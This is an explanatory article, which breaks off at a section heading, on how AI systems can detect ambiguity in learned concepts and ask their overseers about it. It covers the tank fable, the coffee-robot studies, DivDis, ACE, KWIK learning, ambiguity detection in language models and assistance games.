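# When an AI system should ask its overseer about a concept it has learned

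## Asking about a concept instead of a label

Machine-learning systems mostly learn what people want from examples, such as labelled photographs, demonstrations of a task, ratings of answers and written instructions. These examples nearly always fit more than one rule, so a system can match all of them and still have learned a rule that its overseer did not intend. The overseer is the person whose intent the system should follow and who can answer its questions.

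One remedy is for the system to ask the overseer about the concept itself, meaning the property it uses to sort cases or judge outcomes. It can ask whether the property is what the overseer meant, what it covers, and whether it matters at all. Researchers in active learning, the branch of machine learning in which the learner picks its own questions, have mostly studied yes-or-no questions about single cases. Roboticists, researchers in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend) and builders of language models have all worked on questions about concepts, often without reading each other's work.

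### The tank fable

In an old machine learning fable, the US Army wants a neural network that can spot tanks hidden among trees. Researchers photograph a wood with and without tanks, train the network on half the pictures, and test it on the rest. It classifies every test picture correctly, but when the army tries it on new photographs, it does no better than chance. Someone then notices that the researchers had photographed the tanks on a sunny day and the empty wood on an overcast one, so the network had learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones.

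*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, which collects several decades of versions of the tank story, concludes that it probably never happened. Some versions swap the weather between the photos with tanks and those without, and in others the network relied on the angle of the shadows or the way a roll of film was developed. The story likely began with a question that Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist, asked a speaker at a conference in the 1960s. A 1992 version, which *Detecting Tanks* (2015) reprints, already uses the word "legend". There are real cases, however. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) cites a medical classifier that seemed to detect collapsed lungs in scans but in fact detected chest drains, the tubes that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung, so it was useless for patients who had not yet been treated.

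In the fable, all the photographs with tanks were taken on sunny days, and all those without tanks were not. So "contains a tank", "taken on a sunny day" and "bright picture" fit the data equally well. More training on the same photographs cannot distinguish them, and neither could testing on the held-out half, which had the same pattern.

Suppose the network can now send its user label queries, which are requests to classify one particular case. A common method is to choose cases the learner is unsure how to classify. For a network that has learned brightness, those are pictures of middling brightness. In Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions*, an article from an online encyclopedia of alignment problems, the network shows its user random fields of pixels at various levels of grey. The user, unaware of what is going on, truthfully answers "not a tank" each time. These answers only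 refine the network's brightness boundary, so that it learns to count a picture as a tank only if the sunshine is rather strong.

A better label query would use a photograph of a tank under cloud. If the user labels it "tank", the network can rule out brightness as the intended concept. But the network can choose that photograph on purpose only if it is already considering both tanks and brightness as candidate concepts, and the answer rules out only brightness. The intended concept could still be something else, such as "tyre marks in the mud".

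With a concept query, the system asks the user directly about the rule. In Arbital's wording, the question would be "Which of these possible categories did you mean?", with the candidates described in words or pictures. The reply "tanks, whatever the weather" tells the system how to label every photograph, including ones not yet taken. This works only if the user understands the candidates and the right one is among them.

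How far apart can the label and the concept be? *Beyond Prediction* (2026), a study of how models recover concepts from examples in their prompts, offers a measurement. It compares the number of examples that settle the label of one test case (every concept still consistent with the examples agrees on it) with the number that settle the concept (no rival that behaves differently is left). Across the study's settings the median for a single label ran from 7 to 21 examples, and for the concept from 14 to 52. In the 95 runs where the examples did pin the concept down, 82.4% of test cases had a settled label before that point. The other 17.6% stayed open until the last rival fell. Formally, the threshold for the concept is the largest of the thresholds for single cases:

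$$H^*_{\text{concept}} = \sup_{x} H^*_{\text{query}}(x)$$

A system can be right, and justifiably confident, about nearly every case it meets while still holding two concepts that give different answers in other cases. Its confidence about individual cases is therefore weak evidence that the concept is settled.

Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, raise a related problem with labels, which tell the learner whether a case is acceptable but not why. Their example is a service robot whose user wants every pickup followed by a delivery before the next pickup. From labels alone, the learner needed 20 labelled runs to find that rule. It needed 16 when it also asked whether something required was missing and a simulated user replied that the object should be delivered after a pickup. Over the full set of experiments, correct hints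 of this kind saved at most 16% of the label queries, so the learner still relied mostly on labels. Roy and Huang also choose not to show the user the complete rule for approval, since a non-expert cannot judge whether a formula captures exactly what they want. A useful concept query therefore has to ask for more than a label on one case without asking the user to approve everything the system has learned.

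### The robot, the coffee and the laptop

The tank network confuses two concepts. A different ambiguity arises when a system has learned the right concept but cannot determine whether the overseer cares about it. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives the standard example. A person teaches a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee across a cluttered table by giving several demonstrations. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright and avoiding collisions, and the demonstrations pass a laptop on the table at varying distances. Later, the robot carries the cup upright but uncomfortably close to the laptop.

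The owner may be indifferent to the laptop. Or the owner may care a good deal and have had no attention left for it. Merker and colleagues write this down in a way that makes the difficulty plain. The robot describes each path $\tau$ by a set of features $\phi_i(\tau)$, which is the roboticists' word for concepts: distance to the laptop, tilt of the cup, and so on. Each feature has a weight $\theta_i$ for how much the owner cares about it and a second number $\beta_i$ for how consistently the owner attended to it while demonstrating. The chance that the owner demonstrates a given path is then

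$$P(\tau) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i \beta_i\,\theta_i\,\phi_i(\tau)\Big)$$

The demonstrations depend on $\beta_i$ and $\theta_i$ only through their product, $\beta_i\theta_i$. If the owner does not care about the laptop, $\theta_i$ is zero, and if the owner cares but was busy with the cup, $\beta_i$ is zero. The product is zero in both cases, so the distances from the laptop are scattered in the same way. Ten more demonstrations given in the same frame of mind would show the same scatter and would not distinguish the two cases. Most methods for learning from demonstrations implicitly assume that the owner does not care, and give the laptop a low weight.

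With a label query, the robot would carry the cup along one path and ask whether that was all right. A "yes" would approve that one path, but after a "no" the robot would have to guess whether the problem was the laptop, the tilt or something else. With a concept query, the robot names the feature it is unsure about. In the experiments of Merker and colleagues, it picks out that feature from its spread across the demonstrations, tells the person "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and requests a few more demonstrations with the laptop in mind. The question is about a concept, although the person answers by demonstrating. In a follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) keep the coffee scene but let the person choose between two paths, which is less work than demonstrating again.

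### Ambiguity as an alignment problem

A 2014 research agenda by Soares and Fallenstein gave the problem its name in alignment research. Two years later, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, gave its fullest early statement. The paper calls the problem inductive ambiguity identification, which means building systems that detect when the training data leave the classification of a new case badly underdetermined, and that query the user only then. Its worked example is the fable of the tank network. In this retelling the network separates Soviet tanks from American ones, though the 1992 text the paper cites has only tanks and empty woods. The stated goal is a guarantee that after some period a system makes no significant mistakes, because a single one could be catastrophic in the settings the paper considers.

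Taylor and colleagues looked for existing methods that might meet that standard. An active learner keeps every hypothesis that fits the data reasonably well and asks for labels that will eliminate some of them. KWIK learning (for "knows what it knows") is stricter. A KWIK learner classifies a case only when all its remaining hypotheses agree. Otherwise it outputs "ambiguous", and a person supplies the label. A KWIK learner that holds both "the user cares about tank type" and "the user cares about brightness" would ask about an American tank in bright sun. But efficient KWIK algorithms existed only for families of hypotheses far simpler than neural networks, and the method's guarantee fails if the correct hypothesis was never in the set.

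Both methods respond to ambiguity by asking for labels, whereas the approach in the Arbital article aims less to locate a boundary precisely than to notice that there is more than one plausible idea of the boundary, any of which the user could have been trying to convey. One reader objected in a comment that a moderately sophisticated reasoner could work out what was going on, for instance by predicting what a person would say to two proposed classifications of a new image, and that the hard part would then be getting the system to care about asking. Someone pointed out in reply that a system still learning what a "user" is, or what a user "wants", cannot rely on those notions to settle its earliest inferences.

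The objection has held up fairly well on capability. Merker and colleagues give GPT-5.2, a language model, a description of the coffee task and have it pick out the features that a typical person would consider necessary. But the robot still needs to ask its owner whether they mind a cup near this particular laptop, because that can't be worked out from general knowledge.

Stuart Armstrong uses the term "concept extrapolation" for carrying a concept from the setting that defined it into one where the old definition breaks down. Franklin and colleagues, including Armstrong, use death as an example. Before the twentieth century, death was defined by the heart stopping, because permanent unresponsiveness and the decay of the brain always accompanied a stopped heart. Then surgeons learned to stop hearts and restart them. A police AI with the old concept would arrest heart transplant surgeons.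 Franklin and colleagues call this breakdown "model splintering", in which features that used to occur together no longer do, and the label no longer determines which of them to follow.

Some ambiguities arise only after training, so a system that asked all the right questions at the start may still need to ask again. Nobody in 1850 would have seen the point of being asked whether "dead" meant a stopped heart or a dead brain. In the tank fable, by contrast, the photographs were ambiguous from the first day, and a good question then would have removed the ambiguity.

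Armstrong also partly answers a practical worry, that any data set supports an absurd number of candidate concepts. In the AXRP interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he describes images that show a zero above another zero, labelled "zero", and a one above another one, labelled "one". People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but a classifier could use any curve of any digit equally well, which makes hundreds. He suggests using new, unlabelled data to narrow the candidates. Once images with a zero above a one appear, the top and bottom digits imply different labels, so the system should generate a candidate for each. Asking a person to choose between the candidates is only one of the ways forward he considers.

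Practical tests have been narrow. One uses CoinRun, a video game in which the coin that earns the reward is always at the right-hand end during training. Agents trained on it tend to run right even after someone moves the coin. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an algorithm called ACE generalised successfully in this environment, and expresses the hope that it could scale to a full solution of such failures, though success in a single game is weak evidence for that.

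### What people ask when they are the learners

Cakmak and Thomaz (2012), in *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions*, studied what makes a robot's question a good one for the person who has to answer it. Their earlier work had shown that human teachers sometimes ignore a robot's questions, particularly those they think are bad. The paper sorts questions into three types. In a label query, the robot performs a movement and asks whether it was correct. In a demonstration query, it sets up a situation, such as its hand in an unusual starting position, and asks the teacher to show the skill from there. In a feature query, which is their name for a concept query, it asks about some aspect of the task in general terms.

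Cakmak and Thomaz put twelve participants in the robot's place to find out which of these types of question people ask. Each participant learned four tasks from a pair of short videos. The tasks were abstract versions of everyday ones: stacking coloured circles as a "sandwich", putting blue objects in a bin as "laundry", shaking a block over a bin as if salting food, and scooping and pouring with another block. Participants had to ask at least three questions per task and then perform the task in a new arrangement. Each asked an average of about 41 questions. Of all the questions, 82% were feature queries, 14% were label queries and 4% were demonstration queries.

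The feature queries fell into four kinds.

| Kind | Form | Share of feature queries | For the coffee robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance test | Does it matter? | 28% | Does the distance to the laptop matter? |
| Invariance test | Must it have this value? | 35% | Must the cup stay this far from the laptop? |
| Value test | May it have this value? | 27% | May the cup pass over the keyboard? |
| Value request | What may it be? | 10% | How close may the cup come? |

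The four serve different purposes. A "yes" to the relevance test shows that the owner cares, which the demonstrations could not show, but it does not give a distance. The value request does, but it requires more thought from the owner.

The 82% figure needs some care because participants could replay the videos as often as they liked, so they had little reason to request another demonstration. They also knew from experience which aspects of a sandwich or a laundry pile might matter and could ask about those, whereas a robot needs someone to give it a list of them.

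In the second experiment, the robot asked the questions. Eighteen people each taught Simon, a humanoid robot with a head and two arms, to pour cereal, salt a salad and pour a soft drink. After two demonstrations of each skill, Simon asked two questions of one type. It used label queries for the cereal, demonstration queries for the salt and feature queries for the drink, such as "Can I pour at different heights?" At the end, participants ranked the three types of question.

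| | Label | Demonstration | Feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked smartest | 3 | 2 | 13 |
| Ranked most informative for the robot | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| Ranked easiest to answer | 10 | 3 | 5 |
| Average time for the robot to ask | 14.1 s | 7.4 s | 9.6 s |
| Average time for the person to answer | 3.3 s | 24.1 s | 7.2 s |

Most participants (72%) ranked feature queries as the smartest (p = 0.001). One said they showed that Simon grasped the constraints of the task "rather than just trajectories". Label queries were ranked easiest by 56%, but the rankings for ease did not differ significantly (p = 0.21), and participants disagreed about which type was most informative. Feature queries took longer to answer than label queries, largely because a few participants did not understand the question at first. Without those cases, the average answer time for feature queries drops to 4.1 seconds. Simon also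 had to act out a whole movement before a label query, so both types took about 17 seconds from start to finish. The yes-or-no format also lost information. One participant answered "yes" to a question about cereal, then wrote in the survey that this would work only with a full box.

Cakmak and Thomaz paired each skill with only one query type, so a preference for the soft-drink task would look the same as a preference for feature queries. Simon also didn't learn anything from the answers, because they had not committed to a learning method. The experiment shows which questions people find clever, but not whether those questions help the robot.

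In *Learning Perceptual Concepts by Bootstrapping from Human Queries*, Bobu, Paxton and colleagues (2021) later tested that in simulation. A robot had to learn nine spatial concepts, such as "near", "above" and "upright", from labelled scenes. Before the labelling, it asked whether the concept involved a single object, whether absolute or relative position mattered, and whether the objects' sizes mattered. Each answer let it discard inputs it did not need. Learning sped up considerably for all nine concepts, whether the examples came from label queries or from demonstrations. The researchers chose the three questions themselves and simulated the answers, so this is close to a best case. Still, three answers improved the use of several hundred labels, which suggests that concept queries work best alongside label queries.

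In both studies, people wrote the questions beforehand, but the coffee robot has to come up with its own. It must first notice that it can't tell from its demonstrations whether the laptop matters, then decide whether a wrong guess would be bad enough to justify interrupting its owner. If it is also unsure about the distance to the table and the tilt of the cup, it has to choose which to ask about. It has to word the question so that someone who has never heard of a feature weight can answer it. Finally, it has to learn from the reply, even though "yes, it matters" doesn't specify a distance and the owner may have answered in a hurry.

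## Detecting that a learned concept is ambiguous

The coffee robot can't ask about the laptop until it notices that its demonstrations are ambiguous about it. Its confidence is a poor guide, because a model can be as confident in a wrong concept as in the right one. Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, adapted an image classifier to heavily blurred photographs five times, changing only the random seed. The photographs had no labels, so the method adjusted the classifier to make its predictions more confident. All five runs ended with nearly the same entropy (a measure of how unsure the predictions are), between 0.241 and 0.249, but their accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%. The run with the most confident predictions was the second least accurate.

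The system therefore needs another sign of ambiguity, and which one it can use depends on how it was taught. With labelled examples, it can compare several hypotheses that fit them. With demonstrations, it can look for inconsistencies in what the teacher did. With a request in words, it can check whether the words have more than one reading.

### Hypotheses that disagree on new cases

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) introduced DivDis, a method that later work builds on. The paper's running example is a training set of photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand. A classifier that goes by the animal and one that goes by the background would both label every training photograph correctly, but they would disagree about a cow in the desert.

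DivDis trains a single neural network with two or more output layers, known as heads. Every head has to label the training photographs correctly. DivDis also needs a pile of unlabelled photographs from the setting where the classifier will be used, and on these it pushes the heads' predictions towards statistical independence. For each pair of heads, the training loss includes their mutual information:

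$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MI}}(f_i, f_j) = D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\hat y_i, \hat y_j)\,\|\,p(\hat y_i)\,p(\hat y_j)\big)$$

$\hat y_i$ is the prediction of head $i$, and the formula measures how far the two heads' joint predictions are from independent ones. It is zero when knowing one head's prediction doesn't help to guess the other's. The penalty is high if the two heads always agree or always give opposite answers. If only agreement were penalised, one head could achieve a low loss by reversing the other's output, and both would still rely on the same feature. A further term stops a head from giving all the new photographs the same label.

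After training, DivDis ranks the unlabelled photographs by how far the heads' predictions differ, asks a person to label the top few, and keeps the head that gets the most right. Lee and colleagues tested this on photographs of birds and of celebrities, filtered so that a shortcut such as the background predicted the training label perfectly. With 4 labels from the new setting, DivDis did better than two fine-tuning methods that used 128. A person can sometimes choose a head without labelling anything, which is close to answering a concept query in pictures. In a test with images that paired a handwritten digit with a vehicle, heat maps showed that one head relied on the digit and the other on the vehicle, and a single training image was enough to tell them apart.

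*Reliable prediction*, an online essay on when to trust a model's predictions of human answers, warns that picking out the most ambiguous cases can lead to "weird" questions that teach the system little. DivDis is less prone to this problem because it picks from real photographs rather than generating its own.

Training the same network several times and checking where the copies disagree is simpler but works badly, because neural networks are biased toward simple features and the copies tend to share that bias. On the bird photographs, an ordinary pair of networks was right 34.8% of the time on the group of photographs it handled worst, compared with 82.4% for DivDis. Letting a person choose between the two ordinary networks raised the figure only to 36.0%, because neither performed well.

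Testing on more data from the same source doesn't expose a shared shortcut either. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) derives, for a simpler kind of model, how reliance on a shortcut depends on the strength of the correlation and the simplicity of the shortcut. It also proves that relying on a shortcut can improve the test score when the test data come from the same source as the training data. In the tank fable, a network that used the weather as well as the tank might have scored higher on the held-out photographs than one that used only the tank.

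### How much disagreement to expect

DivDis's performance depends heavily on which unlabelled cases it is given. In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) varied how often the shortcut and the intended concept agreed on those cases. DivDis worked best when they agreed on half of them. D-BAT, a rival method that pushes for disagreement on every case, worked best when the shortcut and the intended concept never agreed. Accuracy fell by as much as 30 percentage points in less favourable conditions. Using the second-best choice of network and pretraining lowered it by up to 20 points.

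If the unlabelled cases all repeat the pattern in the training data, neither method can separate the two concepts. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) similarly shows in theory that when the shortcut behaves the same way in every environment that supplies data, the intended features can be impossible to identify, even with unlimited data. It also reports that a few diverse environments can be more useful than many similar ones. The army, for example, would have gained more from data from one cloudy wood than from ten sunny ones.

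ACE, the algorithm tested earlier on the CoinRun game, is more selective than DivDis about where it trains the heads to disagree. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) defines the mix rate as the share of new cases on which the candidate concepts disagree, and the user sets a lower bound for it. Suppose there are 1,000 new photographs of woods and the bound is 10%. ACE finds the 50 photographs that come closest to being "tank" for one head and "no tank" for the other, and the 50 that come closest to the reverse. It trains the heads to disagree confidently on those 100 and doesn't push them to disagree on the other 900. It repeats the selection as the heads change, so small initial differences grow into separate concepts. On the same photographs, DivDis would push the heads to disagree about half the time, including on ordinary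 sunny pictures of tanks, where both concepts give the same answer.

Across six image and text data sets, ACE with a bound of 10% did better than the other methods when the true mix rate was 10%. With a bound of 50%, it did best when the true rate was at least 50%, but did poorly when the rate was lower. The user therefore has to guess low or estimate the rate, which Daniels and colleagues offer a way to do without labels. When scoring the methods, they used the true labels to match each head to a concept, so the results measure how well the heads captured the two concepts but do not measure whether a person would have picked the right one.

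Once a system has both candidate interpretations of a concept, very little information can be enough to choose between them. The ACE agent in *CoinRun* needed a single bit to choose between "get the coin" and "go to the right". A "prudent" version that did not receive this bit pursued the average of the two rewards. An agent that detects an ambiguity may therefore have an alternative to asking, at least when one course of action can satisfy both interpretations.

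### Learners that say "I don't know"

None of these methods guarantees that the system will notice an ambiguity in time. KWIK learning, which Taylor and colleagues considered, gives that guarantee under a strong assumption. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) proposed the framework. The learner must never guess wrong, but it can answer "I don't know", and the aim is to do so as rarely as possible.

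The simplest KWIK learner for a finite list of hypotheses works by elimination. Suppose the list for the tank photographs is "contains a tank", "taken on a sunny day" and "tyre marks in the mud". The next photograph shows a tank on dry ground under cloud. The first hypothesis implies "tank" and the other two imply "no tank", so the learner outputs "I don't know". When the user answers "tank", the learner strikes out the other two hypotheses and never has to ask again, because only one is left.

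Each "I don't know" eliminates at least one hypothesis, so a learner that starts with $n$ of them says it at most $n-1$ times. With 1,024 hypotheses, that could mean 1,023 questions. A learner that predicts by majority vote makes at most $\log_2 1024 = 10$ mistakes, because each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining hypotheses. But nobody can tell beforehand when those mistakes will come, and one of them may fall on the decision that matters most. *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) describes the difference in terms of penalties. KWIK learning corresponds to an infinite penalty for a wrong prediction and a finite one for abstaining. Relaxed versions allow a fixed number of mistakes.

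The learner can reach the limit of $n-1$ questions if its list contains the right hypothesis and, for every possible photograph, a variant that differs from it on that photograph alone. Each answer then eliminates only one variant, so the learner has to ask about every photograph it meets. Model families as flexible as neural networks can represent a great many such variants. A practical system would have to rule out most of them as too implausible, and the guarantee would then depend on that judgement.

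The guarantee also requires the correct hypothesis to be on the list. *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning* (2011) calls this a major limitation, because the standard framework covers only learners that can represent their environment without error.

### When the right hypothesis is missing

Suppose the tank network has two heads, one that uses the brightness of the picture and one that uses the angle of the shadows. The army shows it a tank at dusk. The picture is dim and has no clear shadows, so both heads answer "no tank". Their outputs alone don't distinguish this from agreement between two sound hypotheses. A KWIK learner with the same two hypotheses would also answer "no tank". It asks for a label only when its hypotheses disagree, so it would not receive the one that could expose the error.

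If none of the heads learned the intended concept during training, choosing more carefully between them can't help, as Benoit and colleagues point out. In their experiments, training more than two heads to find the concept brought no meaningful improvement.

An easy but partial safeguard is to ask for occasional labels on cases where all the hypotheses agree. If the unanimous answer is wrong on 5% of new cases, 20 randomly chosen checks have a 64% chance of including at least one error ($1 - 0.95^{20}$), and 59 checks have a 95% chance. A label that contradicts every hypothesis proves that the list was incomplete, but it doesn't identify the missing hypothesis. The method is close to useless for rare errors, since 20 checks have only a 2% chance of including an error if the unanimous answer is wrong once in a thousand cases.

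### Reading demonstrations for signs of neglect

A robot that learns from demonstrations can also use how consistently its owner behaved as evidence. Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying (ASQ), a method by Merker and colleagues, relies on this. In their model, a feature influences the demonstrations only through $\beta_i\theta_i$, the owner's attention to the feature multiplied by how much the owner cares about it. When this product is large, paths that do well on the feature are much more likely than others, so the demonstrations cluster. When it is near zero, the feature has almost no influence on the path, and the distance to the laptop varies with other things that shape the movement, such as where the cup starts and ends.

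ASQ measures this spread as the variance of each feature over the $n$ demonstrations:

$$\sigma_i^2 = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(\phi_i(\tau_j) - \bar\phi_i\big)^2$$

A variance means little by itself, since the tilt of a cup and the distance to a laptop are on different scales and vary by different amounts even for a careful teacher. The robot needs a baseline for each feature, which Merker and colleagues calculate in simulation. For every possible subset of the features, a simulated teacher gives 20 demonstrations, attending to the features in the subset and ignoring the rest. The researchers draw 10 of these demonstrations at random and calculate the variances, repeating this 500 times for each set of demonstrations. This produces two reference distributions per feature, one for teachers who attended to it and one for teachers who did not, and each is close to a chi-squared curve.

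The robot then compares the variances it observed with these references. For a candidate set $S$ of neglected features, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(S \mid \sigma^2) \propto P(S)\prod_{i \in S} P(\sigma_i^2 \mid \text{neglected})\prod_{i \notin S} P(\sigma_i^2 \mid \text{attended})$$

and the robot asks about the most probable set. For a single feature, the calculation is short. Suppose that before looking at the demonstrations, the robot gives a probability of 0.2 that the owner neglected the laptop, and that the observed spread is six times likelier under neglect than under attention. The prior odds are 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25. Multiplying by six gives odds of 1.5, which is a probability of 1.5/2.5 = 0.6. Neglect is now the likelier explanation, and the robot asks. If the spread had been only twice as likely under neglect, the probability would have been 0.33 and the robot would have kept quiet.

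Indifference to a feature produces the same spread as neglect of it, so the robot would ask about every apple and fork on the table if GPT-5.2 did not first pick out the relevant features. This filter also keeps the calculation manageable. Going from eight features to four, for example, reduces the number of possible subsets from 256 to 16.

The filter works less well for owners with unusual preferences. GPT-5.2 is instructed to reject a feature when its relevance is unclear. If it rejects the fruit bowl, an owner who is particular about the bowl would never be asked about it, however widely the demonstrations varied. The simulations could not reveal this problem, because the simulated owners cared about none of the four extra objects.

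A test that looks for large variance is also poorly suited to finding features that stay constant during teaching, which Merker and colleagues themselves list as a cause of ambiguity. If the laptop stood in a far corner during every demonstration, its distance from the cup might hardly vary, and the robot could mistake the small spread for care on the demonstrator's part. The tank photographs had the same defect, since all the pictures with tanks showed the same weather.

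In the main simulation, a robot arm carried a cup near a laptop and a person. The robot received 10 demonstrations that neglected one or two of four features, then up to five more about whichever features it had asked about. When one feature was neglected, ASQ recovered the owner's preferences better than asking about random features did, and it came close to a version that was told which feature to ask about. When two were neglected, ASQ still had an advantage, but its size depended on the pair of features. Ambiguity about a feature did not always do much harm. Even when the simulated teacher ignored height above the table, the robot performed well from the start, because paths that were good on the other three features also tended to be good on height.

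These simulated teachers, like the ones used to produce the reference distributions, either attended to a feature strongly or ignored it completely, which makes neglect fairly easy to detect. Real teachers may attend only partly to a feature, or stop attending to it partway through a movement.

Merker and colleagues also ran a study with 12 people and a real Franka robot arm, but it tested what happens after detection. The robot either asked for more demonstrations without explanation, showed the path it would take and then asked, or named the neglected feature and then asked. The experimenters made sure that it always named the right one. They combined the new demonstrations with a fixed initial set and measured the change in the quality of the robot's paths, on a scale normalised by the range of possible scores:

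| What the robot did before asking | Average change |
|---|---|
| Gave no explanation | −0.018 |
| Showed its current path | −0.016 |
| Named the neglected feature | +0.021 |

Most of the benefit seems to come from how the robot weights the new demonstrations. After naming the laptop, it can treat them as strong evidence about the laptop and weak evidence about everything else. When the researchers removed this weighting, the same demonstrations made the robot perform worse (−0.017). When they applied it in all three conditions, the differences were no longer statistically significant. Participants found the three conditions about equally demanding. Five preferred having the feature named, five preferred seeing the path, and two preferred no explanation. The study supports naming the feature, but whether spread reveals neglect in real people's demonstrations is still untested.

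### Ambiguity in a written request

When a language model has a single written request instead of a set of demonstrations, it can generate several answers or interpretations and check whether they differ in meaning. One measure of this is semantic entropy, $-\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c$, where $p_c$ is the share of sampled answers with meaning $c$. It is 0 when all the answers mean the same thing and 1 bit when they are split evenly between two meanings.

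Sampling fails to detect ambiguity when the model produces the same reading every time. Hu, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Ambiguity in LLMs is a concept missing problem*, give the example "Show all Spanish-speaking gate agents and pilots", where "Spanish-speaking" may or may not apply to the pilots. They asked Meta's Llama-3.3-70B for two interpretations, and it wrote two sentences that meant the same thing. Across 20 ambiguous questions, its semantic entropy, which measures how much its answers vary in meaning, was close to zero.

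But when the researchers inserted a meaningless marker before "pilots", the model produced both readings. To find out why, they used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks down a network's internal state into many features that people can often interpret. The marker had activated a feature associated with the start of a new paragraph or point. Turning up that feature while leaving the original sentence unchanged also produced both readings. However, turning up random features also increased the variety of answers, though by less, so varied answers don't prove that a request is ambiguous.

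Hu and colleagues built a detector on this idea. The model writes two interpretations of a question, with examples in its prompt to encourage variety. The detector then compares the question and the two interpretations by the internal features they activate. For an ambiguous question, the three tend to be further apart. On AMBROSIA, a collection of requests for information from databases, this gave the following accuracy at telling ambiguous questions from clear ones:

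| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Distances from sparse-autoencoder features | 86.25% |
| Distances from Llama's ordinary internal vectors | 77.75% |
| Distances from a separate text-embedding model | 70% |
| Asking the model directly | 46.31% |

For each distance method, the researchers set the threshold where the curves for ambiguous and clear questions crossed in the same data they used to measure accuracy, so accuracy on fresh questions would probably be lower. They also tried to improve the model's own judgement by strengthening features linked to words such as "each" and "all". Overall accuracy rose from 46.31% to 54.61%, but only because the model recognised more of the clear questions as clear. Its accuracy on ambiguous questions fell from 59.3% to 42.8%, so a system relying on this judgement would more often fail to ask when it should.

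Which ambiguities a model can detect also depends on what it knows. In *What Is a Clarification?*, Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026) use the question "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. They call the full set of valid answers the question's "world ambiguity" and the subset that a given model knows and can give its "model ambiguity". Larger models cover more of the valid answers, but even the strongest model they tested fell well short of the full set.

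Their method, CircleClar, estimates model ambiguity with a consistency check. It asks the model several times for all plausible answers and merges the lists. For each answer, the model then writes a more specific question for which that answer would be correct, such as one that names the 1967 film. The model answers this new question several times from scratch, and CircleClar keeps the original answer only if the model reliably gives it again. The model should abstain if no answers survive, give the answer if one survives, and ask the user which was meant if several do.

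The check helps smaller models most. The table gives F1 scores for 1,000 ambiguous questions. F1 combines the share of listed answers that were right with the share of right answers that were listed.

| Model | One request for all plausible answers | CircleClar |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 24.5 | 46.3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 38.3 | 46.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 46.9 | 49.3 |

For the strongest model, asking for a list of readings was nearly as good as CircleClar, and it was better on the AMBROSIA database requests. CircleClar mostly works by removing bad candidates, so it can't recover a reading that the model never listed. It also won't catch a factual error that the model repeats consistently. In most settings, CircleClar's rule for when to ask did better than letting the model decide directly whether to ask. This fits earlier findings that models often recognise an ambiguity when asked about it but answer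 anyway.

Tang and colleagues grade each model against the answers it has learned. This makes sense for measuring how well a model uses its own knowledge, but an overseer also cares about meanings the model hasn't learned. Suppose a user asks who voiced Kaa in The Jungle Book. A model that has learned only about the 2016 film will find one answer, Scarlett Johansson, confirm it every time, and give it without asking which film the user meant. Tang and colleagues would grade that response as correct even if the user meant the 1967 film.

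## Deciding whether to ask or to act

Once the coffee robot has noticed that its demonstrations are ambiguous about the laptop, it can ask its owner, steer the cup well clear of the laptop, or take the direct path and see whether its owner objects. The best choice depends on how likely the laptop is to matter, how bad a mistake would be and how much the owner minds an interruption.

### Assistance games

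In an assistance game, a person and a machine work towards the same goal, but only the person knows the goal at the start. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) introduced this model in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers what people want from their behaviour, and usually assumes that they act as efficiently as they would alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues see two flaws in this approach. First, a robot that adopted its owner's goals as its own would want coffee for itself in the morning. Second, brewing a cup efficiently teaches a robot less about making coffee than explaining the steps or letting it ask what a button is for.

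Formally, the game is a tuple

$$\langle \mathcal{S}, \{\mathcal{A}^H, \mathcal{A}^R\}, T, \{\Theta, R\}, P_0, \gamma \rangle$$

The set $\mathcal{S}$ contains the states the world can be in, such as the positions of the cup and the laptop. $\mathcal{A}^H$ and $\mathcal{A}^R$ are the actions open to the human and the robot, and $T$ gives the probability of each next state. The parameter $\theta \in \Theta$ describes what the human wants, and $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$ is the reward, which is the same for both players. $P_0$ gives the starting probabilities of the states and of $\theta$, and $\gamma$ sets the weight given to later rewards. Only the human observes $\theta$ at the start.

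Because the robot and its owner share one reward, the owner's lost time counts against the robot too, so the robot can weigh asking a question like any other action. The owner also gains by teaching. In an example from the paper, a person makes two office items, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the person values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48. Working alone, they would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. A robot that expects the person to work efficiently would infer only that they prefer paperclips and make 90, worth 46.8. If the person instead makes one of each, they give up 0.04, but a robot that takes this as a hint will make 50 of each, worth 50.

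Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the players have optimal strategies that depend only on the current state and the robot's belief about $\theta$. Computing these strategies is usually intractable because it means planning for every way future observations could change that belief. Practical systems therefore tend to plan only one question ahead.

### What an answer is worth

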